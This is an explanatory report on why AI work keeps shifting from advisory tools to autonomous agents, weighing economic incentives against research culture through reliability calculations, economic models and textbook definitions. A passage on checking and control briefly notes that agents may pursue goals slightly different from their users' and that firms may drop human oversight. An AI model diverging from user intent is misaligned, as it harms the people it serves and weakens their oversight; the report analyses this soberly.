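# Why AI Keeps Turning Into Agents: Economic Pressure and Research Culture Compared

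## What is meant by agents, tools and repeated agentization?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An AI tool gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. Researchers and companies have built many of both since the 1960s, and research programmes and product lines that began with tools have repeatedly shifted to agents. This shift is called agentization. There are two competing explanations for why it keeps happening. The economic explanation is that agents are worth more than tools. The explanation based on research culture is that AI researchers think of intelligence as acting towards goals, so they build systems that act.

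A navigation app is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. The app works out a route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it and does the driving. The self-driving car works out a route and then drives it. Both could use the same route-finding code.

### One calculation, two endings

The best-known statement of this distinction is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximize some parameter P. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent executes A.

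Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. He also pointed out that the same software can often run as either a tool or an agent. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, was in "agent mode" when it competed on *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could just as easily have had it list its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He thought nearly all software of the time separated the calculating step from whatever came after it.

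Karnofsky cared about this because he thought tools were safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a failed tool and a failed agent would look much the same if the system were advanced enough, though he did not accept that tools and agents were indistinguishable in general. For the history of agents, the separable second step matters for a more mundane reason. If it is easy to swap, then anyone with a good tool can often make an agent out of it with little extra work, and what needs explaining is why they bother. A system administrator in the same thread described doing it routinely: write something that answers the question, and once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. (It still produced surprises.)

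The two-step picture fits a single decision better than a long job. Whoever fixes a bug in a large program reads some code, makes a change, runs the tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, though it can recommend collecting more if that would help. A person using it to fix the bug would have to carry out every suggested step and come back with the result, possibly a hundred times. An agent that carried out the steps itself might differ only slightly from the tool in its code, but it would greatly change the person's working day.

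### Agency comes in degrees

Many systems fall between the navigation app and the self-driving car. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that increase agency: how well a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world without a human in between, how much it behaves as if designed for a measurable objective, and how much its decisions depend on one another over a long period. In the paper's example, someone using a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, open and read the papers, and take notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

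Almost every AI system has a measurable objective, even a program that only sorts photographs, so that characteristic does little to separate tools from agents. The distinction depends mostly on the other three.

| System | What the person leaves open | Steps without approval | How directly it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, used for analysis | Which move is best | None; the player makes the move | Only through the player |
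| Video recommender | What to show next | A great many ranking decisions | It fills the screen; the viewer picks |
| Chatbot | The wording and content of a reply | One reply at a time | Only through the reader |
| Coding agent | How to get from a bug report to working code | Long runs of edits, commands and tests | It changes files and runs programs |

The recommender is harder to classify. It looks like a tool, since the viewer can ignore it, yet nobody approves its individual choices. Chan and colleagues also cite work on how a predictive algorithm, depending on its training, can end up shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. The chess engine also becomes more like an agent when it is connected to an online game, because it then plays its own moves, although it still acts only within chess.

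A system can run without an operator and still not count as an agent. Many factory robots run for long periods with nobody at the controls, but Chan and colleagues deny them agency because they stay within the factory and affect only the product in front of them. Whether a system needs approval is also separate from what it can affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats who must authorize an action as a feature of the workflow, and whether anyone can undo the action as a feature of the action itself. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a program might ask for permission as often as one that can delete a customer database.

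Engineers were grading automation on scales long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It puts the coding agents Devin and SWE Agent at the fourth level, where the system involves the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval. OpenAI's Operator, which works a web browser, is at the second, where user and system share the planning and the work. So a company can sell a product as an agent even if, on this scale, the user still has to work alongside it.

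### The waves, and the tools in between

An agent wave is a period in which many groups build agents and money or attention gathers around them. The candidates are these:

- 1966–1972: Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that broke a typed command into steps and carried them out among rooms, ramps and blocks.
- 1980s: Soar, a software architecture for general problem solving, and military projects in autonomy, among them vehicles meant to drive themselves.
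- 1990s: software agents, programs that were supposed to search, filter and negotiate on a user's behalf as the World Wide Web grew.
- 2010s: deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards for the results of their actions, most famously in games.
- 2023: AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that ran a language model in a loop so that it could set itself tasks and work through them.
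- From 2024: commercial agents, which companies sell to write software, operate computers and handle business processes.

Tools had their own periods of success. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules collected from human specialists. From the 1990s through the 2010s statistical methods and supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) produced spam filters, search rankings, translation and image recognition. The first language-model products of the early 2020s completed text or answered questions, but users had to act on the output themselves.

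These periods overlap considerably. Expert systems were on the market in the same decade that Soar was in the laboratory, and image classifiers spread while researchers were training networks to play games. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes AI as a shifting portfolio of techniques, each with its own cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment. This is a better picture than a pendulum, and a more useful one, because where tools and agents coexist, one can compare what customers were buying and what researchers were building under the same conditions.

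### Is it the same thing each time?

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that only the word "agent" recurs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions then in use and found no general agreement. They suspected that each author had started from favourite examples and written a definition to fit. Russell and Norvig's textbook, the leading one in the field, defined an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser noted that, read loosely, this definition makes every program an agent, since every program takes input and produces output.

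Under their own, stricter definition, an autonomous agent has to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its next input. An ordinary spell-checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watched the typist and corrected errors as they happened might qualify. They acknowledged that a thermostat also meets the definition.

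In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) recalls a 1995 warning by the agent researchers Wooldridge and Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term", and argues that something like this has happened. Two papers at one recent AI conference had agents in their titles, but one linked several language models together to make medical decisions, while the other trained agents by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition, and the leading companies do not agree either. OpenAI defines an agent by whether it accomplishes tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic by whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

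Even so, the sceptic is mostly wrong. The simplest counterexample is Shakey, whose builders made an agent without having the word for it. They had proposed their research under the title "Intelligent Automata", and Bent dates the first indexed AI publication to use the word "agent" to 1973, after the project had ended. The technology has also changed completely between waves, so the recurrence is hard to attribute to any one technique. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes three successive paradigms: symbolic systems, then policies learned by trial and error, then language models with memory and tools attached. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) argues that the properties now advertised as new, especially autonomy, were already standard in the research literature of the mid-1990s.

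Labels can seriously distort judgments of how big a wave was. In the 1990s and again since 2024, calling a program an agent has been good marketing, and an unknown share of the programs called agents only gave advice or followed a script. Labels can also hide a wave. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs and found that none showed software agents as a boom. The charts tend to mark 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

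A rule for counting waves therefore has to ignore what the systems are called. A period counts as a wave if several groups, working separately and within a few years of one another, build systems that take a series of steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on earlier results and without waiting for a person to approve it. The work must also attract money or public attention. Requiring paying customers would bias the count towards the economic explanation from the start, and counting only research papers would bias it towards the research culture explanation.

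The rule excludes expert systems, chatbots, the thermostat and the payroll program. Shakey clearly behaved as an agent and drew attention (*Life* magazine called it the "first electronic person" in 1970), but it was one robot at one institute, so it is better evidence about a laboratory and its sponsor than about a whole field. AutoGPT and BabyAGI qualify on attention alone. The Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines so that personal agents could book appointments and make purchases, is harder to classify. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) counts its agents as a separate generation, from 2001 to 2012. The plan produced a great deal of research and several lasting data standards, but the agents never arrived on the scale its creators imagined, and it fits better as the late part of the 1990s wave.

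### The two explanations

Chan and colleagues note briefly that there are economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems, and that many machine-learning researchers explicitly aim to build them. The two explanations differ on which of these motives drives repeated agentization.

According to the economic explanation, agents recur because delegating a whole task is worth more than getting advice on it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's reply to Karnofsky, argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. On this account, builders turn to agents when someone will pay to save the labour of carrying out or approving each step.

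According to the research-culture explanation, agents recur because researchers equate intelligence with acting towards goals. This view is close to the textbook ideal of a rational agent, which picks the action it expects to score best given what it has perceived and knows. On this account, laboratories build agents whenever a new technique makes it possible, whether or not anyone wants to buy them.

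## Why might agents be worth more than tools?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the fullest argument that agents are worth more than tools, and it makes two claims. The commercial claim is that an agent is worth more because its owner doesn't have to pay a person, or wait for one, to act on its advice. The capability claim is that a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments will become more intelligent than one that only answers questions. Either claim could be true without the other. A mediocre agent might be worth buying for the wages it saves, and a laboratory could let a system experiment freely in training and then sell it as a tool.

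### Taking the person out

Gwern argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute for them. Excellent advice on which stock to hold for the next few microseconds is useless to an investor because they could never act on it in time.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that anyone can gain while a person stays in the process. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for a fraction f of the time a process takes, and a machine for the rest. If the machine becomes s times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

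1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

The speedup never exceeds 1/f, however large s becomes. If the reviewer takes half the time, a faster machine can at most double the speed of the process, and if the reviewer takes a tenth, the limit is tenfold. Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision. Faster machines can never make it trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

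The same formula explains why the case for removing the reviewer gets stronger as the machine improves. If a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of review, dropping the review would raise output by 11%. Once the machine is ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and dropping the review would more than double output.

Amdahl's law is about elapsed time, though, and a buyer may have plenty of time. A law firm can pay ten reviewers to work on ten contracts at once, so that no contract has to wait. A faster machine also doesn't change what an hour of review costs. So the argument is strongest where delay loses money, or where there is too much work for the available reviewers. Gwern's example of such a shortage is the US Air Force's trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones.

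The person can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess favours the machine because the rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. A contract reviewer, by contrast, may know something about the client that the software doesn't.

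### How reliable does an agent have to be?

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but doesn't say how much worse. A simple calculation with made-up figures can put a number on it.

Suppose a finished task is worth v. A person using a tool takes h hours over it at a wage of w and always succeeds, so this method brings in v − wh. An agent costs c to run and succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the task stays undone and the failure does damage that costs L. On average, then, the agent brings in pv − c − (1 − p)L. This is more than v − wh whenever

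p > 1 − (wh − c)/(v + L)

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold, the success rate above which handing a task to an agent pays better than doing it with a tool. The numerator is what the buyer saves by using the agent instead of the person. The denominator is the difference in payoff between success and failure, since a failure forfeits v and adds L.

Suppose a completed task is worth 100 (v), the person's time costs 60 (wh), running the agent costs 5 (c), and a failure loses 150 (L). The tool then brings in 40 per task. The agent saves 55 on each task, but a failure leaves you 250 worse off than a success, so the agent must succeed more than 1 − 55/250, or 78%, of the time to be worth more than the tool. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time is worth less than the tool, even though it costs a twelfth as much as the person.

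The buyer can also add a check on the finished work, which costs 15 and catches every failure. A caught failure leaves the task undone but causes no further loss, so the agent now brings in 100p − 20 and the threshold falls to 60%. The check saves 150 each time it catches a failure, so it is worth its cost only if the agent fails more than one time in ten. In this example, a sensible buyer uses a tool when the agent's success rate is below 60%, an agent with a check from 60% to 90%, and an unchecked agent above 90%.

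The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Version of the example | The agent beats the tool above |
|---|---|
| No check | 78% |
| A check costing 15 catches every failure | 60% |
| The same check catches only half the failures | 77% |
| The check catches every failure, and a person with the tool then does the task | 33% |
| No check, and a failure costs nothing beyond the lost task | 45% |
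| No check, and a failure costs 1,500 | 97% |
| No check, and a better tool halves the person's time | 90% |

The last row is a complication for the commercial claim. Better AI makes better tools as well as better agents, and a tool that saves most of the person's time leaves an agent with little left to save. Long jobs are another difficulty. If a job takes a hundred steps and any bad step ruins it, an agent has to get each step right about 99.75% of the time to finish 78% of its jobs. (One that can notice and repair its own mistakes needs less.)

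Buyers should therefore prefer tools until agents are reliable, no matter how much they would pay for an agent that worked. They should switch earlier for tasks where a failure does little harm. For example, searching for a cheap flight is a better first job for an agent than paying a company's suppliers.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to take on tasks that people would otherwise not attempt because searching, getting quotes and following up take too much effort. If the person's time would cost more than the task is worth, the alternative to an agent is leaving the task undone rather than doing it with a tool, and the threshold in the example drops to 62%, or to 20% with the perfect check. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to accept decisions of similar or even lower quality if an agent saves them enough effort, but they are less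 sure how much anyone will pay for this.

Published models of automation have a similar structure. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), the cost of a decision is the sum of the cost of running the automation, the cost of overseeing it, and the expected harm from failures. The best level of automation is lower when failures are more likely or more severe, or when human oversight is cheaper. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the cost of accuracy. A firm should automate a task fully only if each further gain in accuracy is worth more than it costs. It shouldn't automate at all if even the least accurate usable system costs more than it saves.

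### Checking, liability and control

The least realistic part of the example is aח check that takes little effort and catches every failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats human judgment as limited and describes a reviewer who skims an agent's code changes as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. In research it cites on why people accept incorrect AI output, participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A reviewer who skims may catch only half the failures, which in the table is hardly better than no check at all.

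*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents a model in which better routine checks can also lead an organisation to invest less in its people's ability to spot errors. This isn't a mistake, because the organisation's expected costs fall. But if something then disrupts the routine checks, the organisation catches fewer errors than it would have before the checks improved.

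Gwern replies that at some point the human checker isn't worth keeping. People who oversee a good system lose their skills, like drivers who follow satellite navigation, and end up introducing more errors than they fix. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the case for an unreliable agent, because a buyer who drops the checker is back at the 78% threshold for unchecked work.

Liability determines L, the part of the damage that the buyer bears. If the buyer can leave all of it to other people, L is zero and the threshold drops from 78% to 45%. Between those two figures, the agent is profitable for the buyer but a net loss overall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model of competing firms, in which firms cut checking to the minimum feasible level and deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents as their exposure to liability approaches zero. Liability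 is therefore a reason to expect fewer agents only where courts, insurers or regulators make firms pay for the damage.

The law may also become more permissive. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that once automated systems outperform human specialists, company directors could probably meet their legal duties without adding a human check, and that human oversight of such tasks will decline. It also cites an EU regulation that gives a right to human oversight of machine decisions, so the decline is unlikely to be uniform.

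Loss of control is harder to fit into the formula, which assumes that the buyer can tell a success from a failure. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can cover every case in advance, so an agent may pursue something slightly different from what its user wants. A shopping agent, for example, may buy the wrong things. They also describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf but represent those people with small errors. When enough characteristics matter in this model, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. A tool's user can see each recommendation and refuse it before anything happens, which is an advantage the formula leaves out.

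Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. On its own, this claim fits almost any history of adoption, fast or slow. Tying the pressure to success rates, wages and the cost of failure makes the commercial claim easier to test.

### Would agents also be more capable?

Gwern considers the capability claim the more important of the two and offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool. Tools are therefore a special case of agents, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and it can be better where acting helps.

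The logic is sound for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, because adding options never makes the best option worse. But the best agent can be hard to find. Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and where action does help, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its harms. Either condition can fail. A hospital can't let a program learn about drug doses by trying them on patients, and a system trained on limited data may act when it should only have given advice. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and use some of their data just to learn how to handle the extra freedom.

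Gwern acknowledges that the proof doesn't show whether agents are strictly better than tools or only as good. The proof also covers only performance. An agent's ability to refrain from acting is no use to a buyer who wants a guarantee that the system won't act.

Gwern's evidence from machine learning is stronger. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale where examples change from one class to another. It needs roughly a thousand randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within a thousandth of the scale. If it can choose each example, it needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time. The difference is more extreme in robotics. A collection of random arm movements will probably contain no successful grips, so a program trained only on that collection has none to learn from, while a program that moves the arm can improve on its best attempt so far. The Go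 program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

Much of this evidence, however, concerns choices made inside a computation or during training. Gwern says a neural network exercises a form of agency when it chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. By that standard, a program that only labels photographs can have a great deal of agency and still clearly be a tool. The program that selects ten useful examples to learn from becomes a better classifier, but its owner can still use it purely for advice. The capability claim therefore gives laboratories a good reason to train systems by letting them act, but gives customers much less reason to want systems that act for them.

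Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has disputed the claim on different grounds. He sees tools and agents as specialised for different uses, and argues that training on fixed data is very hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. A language model learns to predict the next word through an enormous number of small adjustments, and it couldn't make nearly as many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computing for models such as GPT-3.5, with a small amount of further training to make it a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift that does the heavy lifting for whatever system people build around it.

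This is a serious objection to the capability claim, at least for that generation of models, though the 99.9% figure doesn't show how developers divide their computing today. Gwern himself was surprised at how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. But Barak doesn't dispute the commercial claim. He agrees that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that a developer can turn a predictor into, say, a stock-trading agent with some extra training and suitable instructions. If he is right, static training produces a very capable tool that is cheap to convert into an agent, and competitors have strong reasons to convert it. The main question is then still the economist's, whether the conversion is profitable.

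### What agents might add to the whole economy

The reliability threshold applies to one buyer and one task. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, offers the most direct comparison of tools and agents across a whole economy. It models growth from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World" and an "Agent World". In Tool World, AI raises the output of human researchers by between 10% and 90% but never works alone. In Agent World, AI agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, and each does the work of between one and ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy builds. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, they can multiply faster as computing gets cheaper.

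Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% with no AI. The gap between the two worlds averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy. Much of that difference comes from a minority of runs with explosive growth. Compounding the two median growth rates over twenty years makes the Agent World economy only about 1.65 times as large. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

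Agent World grows faster largely because of how Sytsma defined the two worlds. The size of the human population limits growth only in Tool World, so Sytsma calls the result unsurprising. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma has no direct evidence for this number and tries values a thousandfold apart. For the model, Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, do what people want, and replace workers without disruption. To make up for the lost growth, Tool World would have to offer other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. Sytsma considers that a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe.

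Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than Tool World. The dramatic gains came where agents did at least 90% of the research, because only then were there enough of them to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If that is right, most of the value of agents comes from replacing nearly all human researchers, and a company or country that adopts a few agents may see little benefit over good tools.

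*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) also finds that agents produce more, but for a different reason. In its model, people with different amounts of knowledge take on problems of unknown difficulty. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, whose time is limited. AI systems all have the same knowledge and run on computing power, which is plentiful compared with human time. Autonomous AI can work on problems or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

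Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only gives advice, because advice is useless without a person to take it, and people are scarce. Once everyone who wants an AI adviser has one, the remaining computing power goes unused and its price falls to zero. Autonomous AI can use that computing power on problems that no human has time for.

The least knowledgeable people gain most from non-autonomous AI, which helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs, while the most knowledgeable gain most from autonomous AI, because it can handle their routine work. Suppose an expert can solve 90% of problems and has time to answer two requests for help. Working alone, the expert produces 0.9 units on average. An AI agent that can solve half of all problems would produce 0.5 units alone, which is also its rent in the model. Four such agents would leave two problems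 for the expert, and the team would produce 3.6 units. After paying 2 units in rent, the expert would keep 1.6. An AI that can only advise would not give this expert a comparable gain.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI with little knowledge goes unused if it can only advise, but adds to output if it can work alone. The reliability threshold implies the opposite, that weak agents are worth less than tools. The difference comes from how much harm a failure does. An AI worker in the model that can't solve a problem produces nothing, but it doesn't delete a database or send money to the wrong account. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and at least as productive as people. Both models therefore estimate the value of agents that already work well, and a buyer whose agent fails one time in four can't count on any of that value.

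## Why might researchers build agents whether or not anyone pays?

If intelligence is the ability to act well, the obvious way to study it is to build something that acts. A researcher may learn a great deal from an agent that fails one time in four, even though a buyer would have little use for it. Poole and Mackworth's university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes systems that researchers build to test hypotheses about intelligence or to explore what is possible from applications built to be useful. It compares AI to aviation, where people worked out the principles of flight largely by building machines.

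Poole and Mackworth also note that people have used one new technology after another, from clockwork and hydraulics to telephone exchanges, to build intelligent agents or models of the mind. This habit is much older than any market for AI. But the research-culture explanation holds only if researchers build agents because they believe that intelligence means acting towards goals. There is much more evidence that they hold this belief than that it affects what they build.

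### How intelligence came to mean acting well

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its assigned goal. Their definition of intelligence was broader, and a good tool could meet much of it. An intelligent entity had to have an adequate model of the world, use it to answer a wide variety of questions, get more information when necessary, and carry out the tasks its goals demanded.

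Allen Newell tied knowledge itself to action in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He proposed describing a system only by its goals, its available actions and what it knows, and ignoring its program and hardware. An observer can then predict its behaviour from a "principle of rationality": if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. If a robot needs to recharge and knows that the charger is in the next room, for example, you can predict that it will go there without reading any of its code. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent in order to make such predictions. This leaves no obvious way to describe a system that knows a lot and pursues nothing. (The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the research, so somebody was paying even for the theory.)

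The definition of a rational agent that most students meet comes from "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). An ideal rational agent takes whichever available action has the highest expected score on the performance measure that defines success, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge of its environment that its designers built in.

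Because the definition uses the word "expected", a rational choice can turn out badly. In Russell and Norvig's example, someone crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because nobody could have foreseen the door. Crossing a busy road without looking would be irrational, even though the person would have no evidence of an approaching truck, because looking is an action that improves the expected result. The definition therefore includes gathering information, which is central to Gwern's argument that agents become more capable than tools.

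Russell and Norvig chose this definition from four approaches to AI, which differ in whether they concern thought or behaviour and whether they compare a machine with people or with an ideal:

| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Cognitive modelling: a program reasons in the same steps as a person | Laws of thought: a program draws correct conclusions by logic |
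| Acting | The Turing test: an interrogator can't tell the machine's written answers from a person's | The rational agent: a system takes the action with the best expected result |

Each approach had its own research programme. Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, compared the order and timing of their General Problem Solver's reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems.

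*What Is AI?*, a section of the textbook's fourth edition (2020), gives scientific reasons for preferring the rational agent, none of which depends on what a customer might want. AI doesn't need to imitate people, just as engineers learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds. Logic is too narrow, since someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove acts well without inferring anything, and correct reasoning doesn't produce action by itself. Rationality also has a precise mathematical standard, so researchers can often work backwards from it to a design that provably meets it.

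Other textbooks took the same view. Poole and Mackworth define AI as the study of the synthesis and analysis of computational agents that act intelligently, and say they care about intelligent thinking only insofar as it leads to better performance.

### How far the textbook spread

According to *Stuart Russell*, a speaker's biography from Munk Debates, Russell and Norvig's book is the standard text in AI, and 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. That figure doesn't show what lecturers teach from the book. A University of Pittsburgh lecturer who admired it and taught from it for two years spent little class time on its agent theme. To her, the connection to agents seemed forced for game playing and irrelevant to much of the material on search. The publisher sold the book as "the intelligent agent book", but she thought its merits had little to do with agents.

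In *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, Subramanian (1994), who taught AI at Cornell, was much more enthusiastic about the theme. She called the book the first attempt to present the field's technical results to a broad scientific audience through agents acting in real environments. She thought the chapter on agents explained why people had built the algorithms they had.

This is high praise for the chapter, but it poses a problem for the research-culture explanation. By 1994 search, logical inference, planning and belief networks (diagrams for reasoning with probabilities) already existed, and Subramanian notes that they had come from very disparate communities within AI. A framework that later organised their work can't have caused it. She also says that people had often defined AI around the dream of intelligent agents long before the book, which perhaps only made an older motive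 explicit. The safest reading is that the textbook could have influenced what its students built from the late 1990s onwards, and that any cultural influence on earlier waves must have come from the older ideas of people like McCarthy and Newell.

### What counts as an agent in the textbooks

Franklin and Graesser complained about how broad the textbook definition of an agent is, but the breadth is deliberate. Russell and Norvig use the idea of an agent to analyse systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Under their definition, a clock is an agent that perceives nothing and usually does the right thing, and a calculator's square-root function is an agent whose action is to display a number. Their examples also include a program that takes satellite images and prints a description of each scene, which this report would classify as a tool.

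They call a system "autonomous" to the extent that its behaviour depends on its own experience instead of on what its designer built in. They acknowledge in a footnote that people also use the word for machines that nobody is directly controlling, such as a vehicle that drives itself. By their definition, a spam filter that learns from its owner's mail is fairly autonomous even if the owner deletes every message by hand, while a factory robot that repeats a fixed routine all night with nobody watching has no autonomy.

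One of Poole and Mackworth's examples of an agent is an expert system together with the person who tells it the facts and carries out its advice. A tool and its user therefore make up one agent, so a researcher could accept that "AI is the study of agents" and still spend a whole career on tools.

By 2020 the textbook's description of computer agents was more demanding. *What Is AI?* says they are expected to operate autonomously, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals, which is much closer to what companies now sell. But the same section describes a "standard model" so general that it also covers statistics, where a decision rule minimizes a loss, and economics, where a decision maker maximizes utility. Even an ordinary image classifier fits this model. The section's conclusion that AI has focused on building agents that do the right thing is therefore true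 partly because the model excludes so little.

### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious definition of this kind is mathematical. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

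Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a simple environment counts for much more than any single complicated one.

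Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. The complexities also depend on the choice of programming language, which can change how two agents compare. But the definition is exact enough to check whether it requires a system to act on its own.

A toy version needs only three environments, each lasting four rounds. In every round the system outputs a 0 or a 1 and then sees a digit. In the first environment, Steady, the digits are 1, 1, 1, 1. In Alternating they are 1, 0, 1, 0. In both, the system is only guessing the next digit. It earns 0.25 for each correct guess, and nothing it does affects the digits.

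In the third environment, Lever, the system's choices affect later rewards. Lever starts with a distinctive signal, and its digits are always 1. An output of 1 earns 0.1, but if the system outputs a 0 in the first round, which earns nothing, every later output of 1 earns 0.3. Suppose the shortest programs for the three environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, giving them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

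| System | Steady | Alternating | Lever | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Guesses 1 twice, then continues the pattern | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.356 |
| Does the same, but plans ahead in Lever | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.372 |

The second system is a pure predictor that makes no plans and treats every environment as a sequence to continue. Its guesses count as actions, so the formula scores it like any other agent. Its total is close to the planner's, though this depends on the invented weights.

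The planner still scores higher in the toy case, and the same is true of the full measure, because the sum includes environments in which actions change what happens next. A system that only predicts scores lower in those environments, so anyone who takes the formula as a goal has a reason to build systems that plan.

Planning is different from acting without approval. If a person read each of the planner's outputs, agreed to it and pressed the key, the total would still be 0.372, because the formula doesn't depend on who presses the key. Approval would lower the score only if the environment changed while the person was deciding, or if the person sometimes chose worse. Those same practical considerations make agents valuable to buyers. The formal definition covers the quality of the choices and leaves open whether anyone should supervise them.

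### From a definition to a machine

If the textbook and the formula are both compatible with tools, the belief that intelligence is agency must affect what people build in some other way. According to the usual account, defining intelligence this way leads researchers to write benchmarks that reward acting, and those who do well on them gain prestige and jobs and go on to build agents.

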